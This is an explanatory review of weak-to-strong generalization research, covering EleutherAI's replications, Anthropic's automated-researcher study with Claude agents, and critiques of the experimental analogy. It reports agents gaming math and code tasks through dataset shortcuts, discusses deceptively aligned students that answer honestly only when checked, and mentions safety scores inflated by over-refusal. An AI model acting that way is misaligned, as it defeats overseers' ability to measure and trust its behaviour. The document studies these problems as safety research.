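In one experiment, the trained student relabelled its training data, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. If the first student was more accurate than its teacher, the new labels should have been better than the originals. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement.

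EleutherAI also tested probes, which are simple classifiers that take the student's internal activations as input. It used them to answer the test questions directly, to discard the 10% of weak labels that differed most from the probe's predictions, or to replace the weak labels. The probes occasionally did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but they did much worse on many datasets.

EleutherAI also tested three changes to the loss, and only the confidence loss showed any promise. It did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but its average advantage was not statistically significant (one-sided p = .135 in a paired t-test and .079 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test). The count alone looks more convincing, since a fair coin would come up heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. But both tests also take into account the size of each difference, and the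 loss probably did more harm on the other five datasets than good on a typical one.

From these results, EleutherAI suggested that plain fine-tuning may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If that is right, the ceiling model scores higher because correct labels teach it something new, and better elicitation would not close the gap. The evidence is limited, because the failure of a few methods does not rule out others. Plain fine-tuning clearly left much of the Llama student's knowledge unused when another method raised its result on MATH from −7% to 92%, although that method relied on correct answers from grade-school mathematics.

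EleutherAI's models may also have been too small for the confidence loss to help much, an objection EleutherAI raised itself. Burns and colleagues found that the loss helped most with very large students. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on the original charts by assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size. By that estimate, GPT-4 used about 60,000 times as much compute as EleutherAI's student. In the part of the charts where EleutherAI's models would fall, the confidence loss had made little difference for Burns and colleagues either.

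The estimate is rough, but the objection is reasonable for the confidence loss. It is weaker for relabelling and probes, because no results from larger models suggest that these would start to work.

The results from Lang and colleagues suggest that the student's size only partly explains whether the confidence loss helps. Their student had 14 billion parameters, less than twice as many as EleutherAI's, and the confidence loss raised its PGR on SciQ by about 15 points with either teacher. On BoolQ, the same loss raised PGR by 15 points with the stronger teacher and lowered it by 15 points with the weaker one. Burns and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, in which the loss helped most when the teacher was weakest. Nobody has yet shown which properties of the teacher and the task account for these differences.

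## What Anthropic's automated researchers recovered, and what did not transfer

Trust functions and selective training both need correct answers from a related task. In an April 2026 Anthropic study, Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents look for training methods that don't need such answers. On a task much like reward modelling, the agents raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97, the strongest evidence so far that a low PGR can result from a poor training method. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and partly on code, but another produced no measurable gain when the researchers applied it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable model.

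### The models, the tasks and the human-tuned methods

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a chat model with half a billion parameters. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model from a later generation with four billion parameters. The pair suited Wen and colleagues because the gap between the models was wide, the small model did better than chance on the tasks, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

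The study used three tasks, each with two possible answers. In the chat preference task, the model judges which of two replies is better. In the mathematics task, it judges whether a solution is correct, and in the coding task, whether a piece of code is correct. Each task has one test set that resembles the training data and another that differs from it. PGR is always measured on these held-out tests.

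| Task | Training data and similar test | Different test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Math verification | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME competition, 2024 and 2025 |
| Code verification | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers then spent seven days tuning four known methods. The first trained the student on all the weak labels, and the second only on those the teacher was confident about. The third tried to elicit the student's answers without any labels. The fourth used reinforcement learning to train the student to write critiques that would help the teacher judge. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preference, and most scored around 0.2 on the other tasks.

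### Five days of automated search

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated computing environment, the code for the human-tuned methods, and tools for training models. They posted their findings to a shared forum and exchanged code, but decided for themselves what to try. The researchers removed the correct labels from these environments, so to test a method, an agent sent the method's predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The agents could do this as often as they liked, so their PGR of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

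The agents took five days and 800 agent-hours to reach that score, and used about $18,000 of computing and model use. The comparison with the two researchers is not a fair one, because the agents started from the researchers' code and worked for much longer. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would have put in about 112 hours. But who found the method matters little for explaining why students fall short, since PGR rose by 0.74 with the same models and weak labels.

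The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, mostly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that they still reached almost three times the human-tuned score. More than half of the improvement therefore did not depend on the researchers' hints.

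Wen and colleagues tracked the complexity of the agents' methods by counting lines of code and having Claude rate them. Complexity rose along with PGR early in the search, but later PGR kept rising while complexity barely changed. This is some evidence that the later gains did not come from piling up tricks until something fit this dataset.

Some of the methods were very simple. One trains the student twice through the half of the examples on which the teacher is most confident, then three times through all of them at half the learning rate, so that the later, noisier labels change the student less. Its PGR was 0.68. Human researchers had tuned a similar method, training on confident labels, without getting beyond 0.23. Such a large difference from such a small change suggests that 0.23 was an easy baseline to beat. It also supports the view that weak-to-strong methods are immature, since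 experts had not found this simple recipe in a week of tuning.

### A probe that looks for consistency

A method that reached 0.93 checks whether the strong model picks the same reply when the order of two replies is swapped, since the order doesn't change which one is better. This check requires no labels.

1. **Find a direction.** The method shows the strong model every pair of replies in both orders and records its internal activations. For each layer of the model, it trains a probe to find a direction in the activations along which the answers stay consistent when the replies change places. It keeps the layer where the probe fits best.
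2. **Choose the sign.** The probe sorts the replies into two groups but cannot tell which group is the better one. The method chooses whichever reading agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. **Select the training data.** When the probe and the weak label agree, the example gets a weight equal to the higher of their two confidences. When they disagree, it gets a very small weight. The method resamples the training set by these weights and trains the student on it once, with the weak labels as targets.
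4. **Refine the student.** The method makes small random changes to some of the student's parameters and tests each change, and its exact opposite, on 200 unlabelled training examples. It then moves the parameters towards the changes that made the student more consistent and more confident. Wen and colleagues call this an evolution strategy.
5. **Combine 16 students.** It repeats the whole process from 16 random starting points, averages each student's answers over both orders, and combines the results after removing outliers.

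The score in the refinement step is the average over examples of

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

where p is the student's probability that the first reply is better, and p′ is the same probability after the replies change places. Suppose the student gives the first reply 0.9. If it gives the other reply 0.1 when that one comes first, its answers match and the score is 0.8. If it again gives 0.9 to whichever reply comes first, it is merely favouring the first position, and the score drops to 0.16. An undecided student, with 0.5 both times, scores zero.

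This score does not measure which reply is better. A student that confidently preferred the worse reply in both orders would also score 0.8. The refinement can only help if the student already prefers the better reply on most examples, so the method depends on the earlier steps to produce that preference.

The last step, averaging over both orders and 16 students, would probably also help a model trained on correct labels. Wen and colleagues do not report doing this for their ceiling model, so the ceiling may be too low, which would make the PGR a little too high.

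### A model of the teacher's mistakes

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, keeps every example but tries to correct the labels. It estimates the right answer from the weak label and the strong model's preference.

1. **Record the strong model's preference.** Before any fine-tuning, the strong model chooses between the replies under several wordings of the prompt and in both orders. With three wordings, this gives six measurements per example. Each measurement is a margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of answering A and B. The average margin shows which reply the model prefers, and the spread shows how stable that preference is.
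2. **Estimate the teacher's error rates.** The method fits a statistical model of how often the teacher picks each reply when it is right and when it is wrong. These rates vary from example to example, depending on the teacher's confidence, the average margin, the spread, and whether teacher and student agree.
3. **Correct the labels.** Bayes' rule combines the weak label with the strong model's preference. If the teacher is reliable on examples of this kind, the weak label dominates. If it is not, the result falls back on the strong model's preference.
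4. **Train and repeat.** The student trains on the corrected labels. Its predictions then replace the original preferences, and the method estimates the error rates and the labels again. It does this twice.

Alternating between estimating hidden answers and refitting the model is called expectation–maximisation, or EM, and Wen and colleagues name the method after it.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a probability of 0.7 and the teacher chose B. If the teacher is right 80% of the time on such examples, the corrected probability of A is 0.37, and B remains more likely. If the teacher is right only 55% of the time, the corrected probability of A is 0.66, and the label changes from B to A.

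The method estimates the teacher's error rates without access to correct answers. It chooses the rates that best explain the weak labels given the strong student's preferences, so the estimates depend largely on how often the teacher agrees with the student. If both models made the same mistake, the wrong label would look reliable.

### How much comes from the student itself

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods. None of the five is listed with a score of 0.97, so the method behind that headline result is harder to assess than the others.

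| Method | PGR | Taken from the weak teacher | Taken from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with evolution | 0.93 | Sign of the probe, labels and confidence | Activations, and consistency between the two orders |
| Model of label errors | 0.78 | Labels and confidence | Preferences before training, then the student's predictions |
| Selection by similarity | 0.75 | Labels and confidence | Internal representations, used to choose half of the examples |
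| Confident examples first | 0.68 | Labels and confidence | Nothing beyond ordinary training |
| Smoothing of unlearnable labels | 0.62 | Labels | Its own relabelling of the data, and how much it learns from each example |

The similarity method is more likely to keep an example if, among other things, it has the same weak label as examples that the strong model represents in similar ways. The smoothing method trains the strong model on each half of the data and has it relabel the other half. It then moves the new labels towards 0.5 wherever training did little to reduce the model's error.

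In four of the five methods, the strong student helps decide which labels to believe or what they should be. The two highest-scoring methods rely on it most. In the consistency probe, the weak labels determine a single yes-or-no choice about the probe's direction and serve as targets in one short round of training. Everything after that depends on the student alone. Wen and colleagues give no scores with either the weak labels or the student's knowledge removed, so their separate contributions can't be calculated. The student's knowledge was not enough without a good way to use it, since the human-tuned method that used no labels scored at most 0.23.

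The 0.97 is good evidence that the student had the ability and that ordinary training left most of it unused, at least on chat preference. It is weaker evidence that the weak labels contained enough information to identify the right answers, because much of the missing information may have come from the student. Wen and colleagues say they considered methods "with or without leveraging generalization" from the weak labels, a broader problem than the one Burns and colleagues had set. Methods that draw on the student's own knowledge should work best where the relevant concept is already salient in the student.

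### Transfer to mathematics and code

The agents had searched for methods only on the chat preference task. Wen and colleagues had meant to include mathematics and code, but on those tasks the agents found ways to score well without using the teacher or the student's abilities. In mathematics, they could choose the most common answer to a problem, which was often correct. In code, they grouped the programs by the AI model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more errors, or ran the programs against tests.

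The researchers therefore kept mathematics and code for a separate check. They applied two of the chat-preference methods to these tasks, adjusting settings without adding or removing components. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's heavy reliance on the answers the student gave before fine-tuning, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. They do not say which method it was. The description would fit the model of label errors, but Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' second-best method, which would suggest one with a higher score.

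The 0.94 on mathematics deserves more weight than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed the method on mathematics. It is also a better check than the built-in test sets with different data, because on mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the dataset still did well on those test sets, which contained the same patterns. The score of 0.47 on code is about twice what human tuning had achieved, but leaves more than half of the gap unrecovered. Better methods may exist for code, or the student may have less to contribute there.

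### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried the model of label errors on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and a dataset of comparisons between more and less helpful replies. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The technical account identifies the method tested on Sonnet 4 as the EM approach, one of the top performers, with a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. Many readers will think the 0.97 method failed this test, because Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' "most effective method" and The Decoder's news report, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, describes it as the winning method. No result has been published for the 0.97 method on a production model.

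Wen and colleagues attribute this result to how they measured Sonnet 4's preferences. The model had to answer A or B in a single token, without reasoning first, and the resulting margins were too small to correct many labels. In the earlier example, a preference of 0.7 for reply A was enough to overturn the label of a teacher that was right 55% of the time. If the strong model gives A only 0.52, the corrected probability of A is 0.47 and the label doesn't change. With margins that small, the method does little more than train on the weak labels with reduced confidence.

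Wen and colleagues suspect that the method failed to elicit Sonnet 4's preferences here but has no fundamental problem at scale. They suggest two alternatives that they did not try: letting the model reason about the replies before choosing, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the text of each reply. Their suspicion is plausible, since a model as capable as Sonnet 4 can presumably tell many good replies from bad ones. But the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from another, which is that the comparisons in production data may be harder to judge than those in the public datasets. In that case, better questioning would increase the margins only slightly.

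Wen and colleagues give no teacher or ceiling score for the Sonnet 4 test, so there is no PGR to compare with the 0.78. The test covered only one method. It did not include the consistency probe, which reads the model's activations and so might find preferences that a forced choice between two letters misses. The agents also did not search directly on a large model. Wen and colleagues note that approaches using reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models because those models were not capable enough, and that these approaches might work better on larger ones.

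### The follow-up with Claude Opus 4.8

Automated research later had more success with a production model, on a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training that reduces ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to whatever the user believes).

Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.8 agents and open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents worked on one kind of misbehaviour at a time and tried to improve three to five public benchmarks at once, as Wen and colleagues had recommended after the mixed transfer results in April. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, they also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to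 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the results did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. Over about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the measured safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

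This resembles weak-to-strong training only superficially. Sonnet 5 is the less capable model, but the difference is small. It scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the Opus version scores 158. More importantly, Sonnet 5 selected its training data using results from Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model puts another through difficult conversations and a judge model scores its behaviour. Sonnet 5 could discard any dataset that the audit showed had not worked, so success did not depend on how well the student learned from a weak teacher's labels.

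The 65% also differs from PGR because it measures progress from the early model's audit score towards a perfect score, without using a teacher's score or a trained ceiling. It is probably a little high because it is the best of more than 50 attempts on the same audit.

An audit score can also rise because a model has become too quick to refuse. In a similar experiment on GLM-4-32B, an open model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0 on a combined safety measure but refused more harmless requests than the original model. The best attempt that passed the checks for such side effects scored 21.6. Chen and colleagues also checked the Opus model for excessive refusals, but did not test whether its improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

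The follow-up therefore bears only indirectly on why students recover part of the gap. It makes it less likely that the Sonnet 4 result reflects a general inability of automated research to improve production models. Chen and colleagues studied problems that have benchmarks. They distinguish these from tasks that people cannot easily supervise, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed.

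## The view that the experiments are a poor analogy

A PGR measured between two existing models matters for alignment only if it predicts what would happen when people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Critics doubt that it does, whether the score is high or low. A method could score 0.97 because the student has trouble copying a small model's errors, then fail with human supervisors whose errors the student can easily predict. A method could also score only 0.1 because its teacher is a small model that sees each question once, yet work well for experts with time and good tools. The test on Claude Sonnet 4 is some evidence that a high score may not carry over to new settings, although the way the researchers questioned the model may explain the result.

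In their original study, Burns and colleagues described two important differences between their experiments and the real problem, imitation saliency and pretraining leakage, and thought that both could make their results too optimistic. Other differences probably lower today's scores, and it is unknown whether several more raise or lower them.

### Students that can predict their supervisors

Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text as current models do. Imitation saliency is the concern that this skill will make human errors easy to copy. Suppose people label film reviews for such a model and often miss sarcasm. The model can judge a review correctly, but it can also predict how a reader who misses the sarcasm would judge it. That prediction fits the labels better, and the model can already produce it without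 learning anything new. In the experiments, the student usually has to work out its teacher's habits from the labels, because its pretraining did not train it to imitate small language models. Larger students in the original study copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. If human errors are easier to copy, the experiments overestimate how much of the performance gap models would recover under human supervision.

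Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this concern. They added a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every question, with the weak supervisor's answer filled in, so the student could match its teacher perfectly by repeating the answer in the prompt. With naive fine-tuning, the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although the student still did noticeably better than its teacher on several tasks.

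In a second experiment, the student could imitate the teacher without being given the answer. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of SciQ questions. The teacher could use only some of the representation's features, while the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce anything the teacher did. After training on 13,000 of the teacher's labels, the student was not substantially more accurate than the teacher. The researchers then randomly flipped correct answers to make a different set of labels that was only as accurate as the teacher's. A student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels were.

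Both experiments show that easy imitation can remove most of the gain, but neither shows how large the problem would be with human supervisors. Copying a label from the prompt is easier than predicting a human judgement. A more realistic test would pretrain a student on a large amount of its teacher's writing before fine-tuning it on the teacher's labels. No published experiment appears to have done this. It would also help check newer results, because pretraining data now include a lot of text from older language models, and a recent student may already have learned how such a model tends to answer.

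Being able to predict the supervisor's mistakes could also help. A model that has learned that people overrate flattering replies might predict a high rating for such a reply and still identify it as poor. The label-error method from the study by Wen and colleagues uses a crude version of this idea to estimate where the teacher is unreliable. Naive fine-tuning can't use such knowledge, because it rewards the student only for predicting the label. How much damage imitation saliency does may therefore depend on the training method.

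### Answers already seen in pretraining

Pretraining leakage is the possibility that the student's pretraining data already showed people doing the test tasks well. The data contain a great deal of human work, probably including forum discussions of science questions much like those in SciQ, so fine-tuning may only have to bring that behaviour back. A superhuman system could have acquired its most important abilities without seeing anyone demonstrate them, for example through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues expect these latent abilities to be harder to elicit, which would again make current scores too high.

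"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes a first test of students without pretraining leakage, in which AlexNet supervised DINO image models that had not trained on any classification task. With AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, the students reached PGRs of 58% and 42%, so a student can outperform its teacher without having seen the answers in pretraining. The experiment does not show how much leakage raises scores on language tasks, because there was no version with leakage to compare it with. Categories such as dogs and cars are also familiar concepts that probably stand out in photographs, so they may be much easier to elicit than knowledge that no person has.

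Similar students recovered less of the gap in later experiments. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, two small image classifiers, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, supervised students from the DINO family. Naive fine-tuning recovered between 14% and 27% of the gap on average, and RAVEN, a method that combines three teachers, recovered between 19% and 31%. These teachers were trained on different data from the data they labelled, which can lower recovery with or without leakage. People who supervise a superhuman system would also have to judge unfamiliar work. In the standard design, the teacher labels data much like its training data, so its labels are probably better than they would be in practice.

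But leakage does not guarantee a high score. Students trained by the weakest chess supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, despite having chess games in their pretraining data. Those games recorded the moves people played, though, which were not necessarily the best ones.

Yao and colleagues studied in a simulation how the content of pretraining affects the result. Their inputs are vectors of random numbers that vary more along one direction, v, than along the others. This direction stands for the main concept a model picks up in pretraining. The correct answer depends on a direction v\*, and the match between the two is

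ρ = |v · v\*|

where both vectors have length 1. When ρ is 0, pretraining was irrelevant to the task, and when ρ is 1, it found exactly the right concept. After a short period of training on weak labels, the student outperformed its teacher only if ρ was above a threshold. At ρ = 0 it learned essentially nothing. The simulation supports the idea that weak labels work by drawing on what pretraining supplied. But a relevant concept is not the same as a leaked answer, and a student could have the concept without having seen anyone do the task.

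The experiments by Yao and colleagues on real language models varied the amount of pretraining but not its content. A 7-billion-parameter Pythia student failed to beat its 1-billion-parameter supervisor on human preference data at roughly the first 15 of 154 saved checkpoints. Later checkpoints had been trained on more text of every kind, so their success could come from general ability, from exposure to similar conversations, or from both. A direct test would pretrain two copies of a language model, one of them without any text that resembles the test tasks, and compare their PGRs. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

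### Labels given once, without help

The weak supervisor in a typical experiment answers each example in a single pass. It cannot look anything up, run a program, get an explanation from the student, or revise its answer. People supervising an advanced system could do all of these things. Burns and colleagues group such techniques under scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise better, and regard them as complementary to methods that help a student generalize beyond poor supervision. The experiments mostly leave out scalable oversight, so the students may do worse than they would under well-equipped human supervisors.

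A better teacher may improve the student without raising PGR. In the SciQ experiments by Lang and colleagues, a better teacher nearly halved the student's mistakes but left PGR almost unchanged. Low PGR in current experiments may therefore understate how well a system with a better teacher would perform, even if PGR stayed the same.

Letting the student choose which examples the supervisor labels might help less than one would expect. The student will learn faster how the supervisor judges, which is useful when the supervisor's mistakes are random or rare. If the mistakes are systematic, the student may only learn to predict them sooner, unless it can also recognise them as mistakes.

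Human supervisors could also decline to label what they can't judge. Burns and colleagues simulated this with chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings come from people trying to solve them. They fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy puzzles only, with rating cutoffs between 800 and 1300. Fine-tuning improved the models' average performance across all puzzles, but on those rated 2000 or above they did no better and sometimes slightly worse. Preliminary results on language tasks looked more promising, but GPT-4 estimated the difficulty of those questions, and its errors may have put some hard ones in the easy group.

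The compute gap between teacher and student may also be too large in some experiments. Burns and colleagues studied pairs that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in compute. They propose using the method to align the first AI system that can automate alignment research, which they assume would be only moderately superhuman. They suggest that the gap in that case would be perhaps four orders of magnitude in effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms. If so, results from the widest pairs would be too pessimistic for tasks like chess, where recovery fell as the compute gap grew. A narrower gap would not improve recovery on the language tasks, where larger students recovered more.

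### Small models and yes-or-no questions

In most experiments, the supervisor and student work in much the same way. Lang and colleagues point out that their weak and strong models differ only in size, whereas future strong models may also differ from their supervisors in reasoning and planning. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because a greater difference between supervisor and student could help or hurt.

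*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) distinguishes elicitation, which draws out what the student already knows, from complementary knowledge, which the teacher has and the student lacks. When the teacher is wrong about a question and the ceiling model is right, a correct answer from the student must have come from elicitation. On the examples used to train the student, complementary knowledge contributed at least as much as elicitation. People probably have more knowledge that a strong model lacks than a small model with similar training does, so the experiments may understate what human supervisors could contribute. But people's mistakes may also be more familiar to the student, so the overall effect could go either way.

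The yes-or-no format also limits what the experiments can show. With only two possible answers, a student that rejects a wrong label automatically gives the right one. But a student that rejects its teacher's bad program can still write another bad one. A program also contains much more information than a yes or no, and some of it may be useful even when the program has a mistake. The chess and ImageNet tasks both have many possible answers, and their PGRs range from almost zero to 58%, so the number of answers alone does not determine how much a student recovers.

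Several of the best methods rely on the two-answer format. The original confidence loss balances the student's hardened predictions between two answers, which Burns and colleagues consider practical only when there are few possible answers. The consistency probe in Wen and colleagues' study needs a pair of replies to swap. Neither method has an obvious equivalent for a request to write a long report, so high scores from these methods are weaker evidence about open-ended work than about other two-answer tasks.

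In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) tried to bring the experiments closer to practical alignment. For safety, models had to distinguish 6,421 unsafe prompts from 5,047 safe ones. For legal reasoning, they had to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium on both tasks. For toxicity, GPT-1 and GPT-2 models continued a piece of web text, and Perspective API, an automated tool, rated the continuation's toxicity.

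The table gives their numerical results, with PGR calculated from the scores. Lower toxicity is better.

| Task | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, one supervisor | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Safety, several supervisors voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 17% |
| Toxicity of continuations | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 63% |

Ye and colleagues give a PGR of 0.373 for toxicity, but that is the share of the gap the student failed to recover. On the safety task, combining several supervisors raised the student's score by only 0.4 points and the supervisors' score by slightly more, so PGR fell. The legal results appear only in a chart, where the student again does better than its supervisor.

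The pilot study covers new subjects but does little to improve the analogy. The safety and legal tasks are still yes-or-no questions, and the models are much smaller than the largest ones in the original study. ChatGPT wrote safe prompts for the safety dataset, while the unsafe ones came from existing benchmarks, so a classifier could have told some of them apart by their style. The toxicity task is more informative because the models had to write text, but a method that makes GPT-2 less toxic may not work for a system whose harmful outputs people can't recognise.

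### Students with no motive to mislead

The experiments also assume that the student has no reason to hide what it can do. Burns and colleagues make this assumption about base models, which have only been pretrained. They expect such models to be intelligent but to lack long-term goals, and therefore not to be deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. A future student with such goals could answer correctly when people can check its answers and mislead them when they cannot. Its PGR could still be close to 1, because PGR is measured only on questions whose answers the experimenters already have.

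Lang and colleagues raise a related problem for their own method, in which the student helps decide when to ignore the weak labels. They cite earlier work on strong models deceiving weak ones, and warn that their classifier for identifying the student's correct answers might not be reliable in future systems. More generally, methods that rely more on the student's judgement are more vulnerable if the student is dishonest, and the highest-scoring methods that Wen and colleagues describe rely heavily on that judgement. Ordinary weak-to-strong experiments don't test for this problem, so they can't show how large it is.

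Even an honest student may perform worse in use than on a test. Training an assistant with a reward model means searching for high-scoring replies, which tends to turn up replies that the reward model scores too highly. Burns and colleagues left this step to future work, so their PGRs could overstate how well a finished assistant would behave.

### Whether people would supervise this way

Some critics question the situation the experiments are meant to represent. If an AI system proposed two actions that nobody could understand, a person asked to choose the better one would be guessing. Developers would know that such labels were worthless and would probably stop collecting them. They could instead train the system to follow instructions on many tasks that people can judge, then tell it in general terms what they want, such as doing the job well without hurting anyone. On this view, a plain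 instruction to a capable model is a strong baseline that any method using weak labels should beat.

Existing results partly support this objection. Weak labels made some of the original chess students worse, and in experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues they barely improved the larger OLMo2 student on general knowledge. But the labels did help the Qwen3 students in those experiments, which gained between 4.9 and 6.6 points.

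Instructions also rely on generalization from limited supervision. A model learns to follow them from examples that people can judge, and developers then have to trust that it will follow them the same way on work that people can't judge. Burns and colleagues also suspect that pretraining leakage helps prompting even more than it helps fine-tuning, because a prompt works well when the model has probably seen similar tasks. If they are right, instructions look like a better baseline today than they would be for a system with abilities that nobody had demonstrated to it.

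The same critics find it unclear what the student should learn when the labels are preferences. In the reward-modelling experiment, human comparisons are the ground truth and the small model's predictions of them are the flawed labels. When a person is the supervisor, the student improves on that person's labels only where the person misjudged which reply better served their own aims. A small model's wrong labels may come from errors about the content of the replies or about what people value, and its error rate doesn't distinguish the two.

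A further objection is that weak-to-strong generalization may not be an alignment technique. The term can refer to an experimental setup, to the finding that students outperform their teachers, or to methods that increase the effect. As a setup, it models the oversight problem, and researchers could use it to test any method for getting good behaviour from limited supervision. It is less clear what it would mean to apply it to a real system. If developers already trust a strong model not to deceive them, they could get labels from that model instead of from a weaker one.

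One reply is that the small model is only a stand-in for people, who would be the weak supervisors in practice. Naive fine-tuning then roughly represents training a system on human judgements without correcting for human error. To turn this into a technique, developers would still have to specify how people produce the labels and how the system should use them. A high PGR doesn't determine those details, although it may help developers choose between methods once the details are settled.

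### What the student is able to represent

A Bayesian explanation of why students outperform their teachers gives a more basic reason to doubt that the effect will last. Suppose 90% of the weak labels follow the correct rule and 10% follow a wrong one. A student that can represent only the two separate rules will learn the correct one, because it fits more of the labels, but a student that can also represent the mixture will learn the mixture, because it fits the labels best. The first student outperforms its teacher because its range of hypotheses is limited.

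This account predicts that the effect will eventually disappear as students become more capable and receive more labels, because they will be able to model their teachers fully, including the mistakes. The original results show the opposite trend for language tasks, where larger students agreed less with their teachers' errors. The prediction and the results are compatible if even the largest students were still far from modeling a small language model accurately. Human errors may be easier for students to model, because they are pretrained on so much human text.

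The explanation also limits what one should expect from weak labels beyond human level. If they work by pointing the student towards the closest behaviour it learned in pretraining, that behaviour has to be good enough for the task. The pretraining data contain competent human work on ordinary tasks, but nothing better than human work for superhuman ones, so the student would have to go further using general habits of learning that it didn't get from human examples. This may be possible, since language models do answer some questions that nobody has asked before, but it differs from the process the experiments are thought to measure.

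One proposed remedy is to treat each weak label as limited evidence. Suppose the student starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of giving the right answer over its supervisor's answer. If every revealing mistake in the labels halves those odds, they favour imitation after ten mistakes. If instead the first mistake divides the odds by 2, the second by the square root of 2, the third by the fourth root of 2, and so on, the odds never fall by more than a factor of 4, so they stay above 250 to 1 however many labels the student sees. It is hard to decide how much total influence the supervisor should have, because the same limit also restricts what the student can learn from correct labels.

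### The case for an imperfect analogy

Burns and colleagues presented their experiments as a setup for others to refine, not as a faithful copy of the future problem of supervising superhuman systems. Earlier empirical work mostly had people supervise models less capable than themselves, while work on superhuman systems was largely theoretical or used toy problems. Having a weak model supervise a stronger one removes what Burns and colleagues consider one of the main differences between earlier experiments and the real problem. They said that researchers should list the remaining differences, test how much each one matters, and update the setup as they learn more about advanced systems.

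Burns and colleagues also proposed a practical check. If these methods are on the right track, some of them should already be useful, for instance by letting researchers align GPT-4 with only GPT-3-level supervision. That would save human labour today. Success would not prove that the methods work for superhuman systems, and Burns and colleagues warn against choosing research for its immediate usefulness at the expense of a realistic setup.

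This is a good argument for running the experiments, but it gives no reason to assume that their scores will transfer. Later research has focused far more on raising PGR than on making the setup more realistic. Wen and colleagues' study, more than two years after the original, still used a small teacher and tasks with two possible answers. A few researchers have replaced the weak model with human labellers, which tests the analogy most directly. Other checks need neither human labellers nor a superhuman model. Researchers could pretrain a small student on its teacher's writing, or leave test-like text out of a small pretraining run, and measure how much PGR changes.

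## The view that weak supervision has a real ceiling

A third explanation attributes the shortfall to the labels. If a weak supervisor is wrong in a consistent way, its labels may not contain enough information to identify the right answers, however good the training method is. This explanation has the most mathematics behind it. Several teams have proved limits on how much a student can outperform its teacher, using simplified learners. But most of these limits apply to only one way of training, and the best-known one is usually far too loose to explain a PGR of 0.1.

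### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions and gets 20% of them wrong, always on the same kinds of question. A student trained on those answers could learn to "give the correct answer" or to "give this teacher's answer". Only the second rule fits all the labels, since the first disagrees with the 20% that are wrong. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, because even unlimited labels from this teacher would not be enough to determine the correct answers.

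Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss, evidence for imitating the teacher over following the truth builds up quickly. If the teacher is right 80% of the time, a student that follows the truth does best by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of about 0.50 nats per label. A perfect imitator of the teacher has zero loss. After 20 labels, the imitator assigns the teacher's labels a probability about 22,000 times higher than the truth-following student does. With unlimited data and a student that can represent the teacher exactly, minimising the loss makes the student identical to the teacher, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.

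Any ceiling must come from the teacher's systematic errors, because random errors average out. A student whose teacher gets a random 20% of questions wrong can still learn to answer every question correctly, for a PGR of 1. More data helps this student but eventually hurts one whose teacher makes systematic errors.

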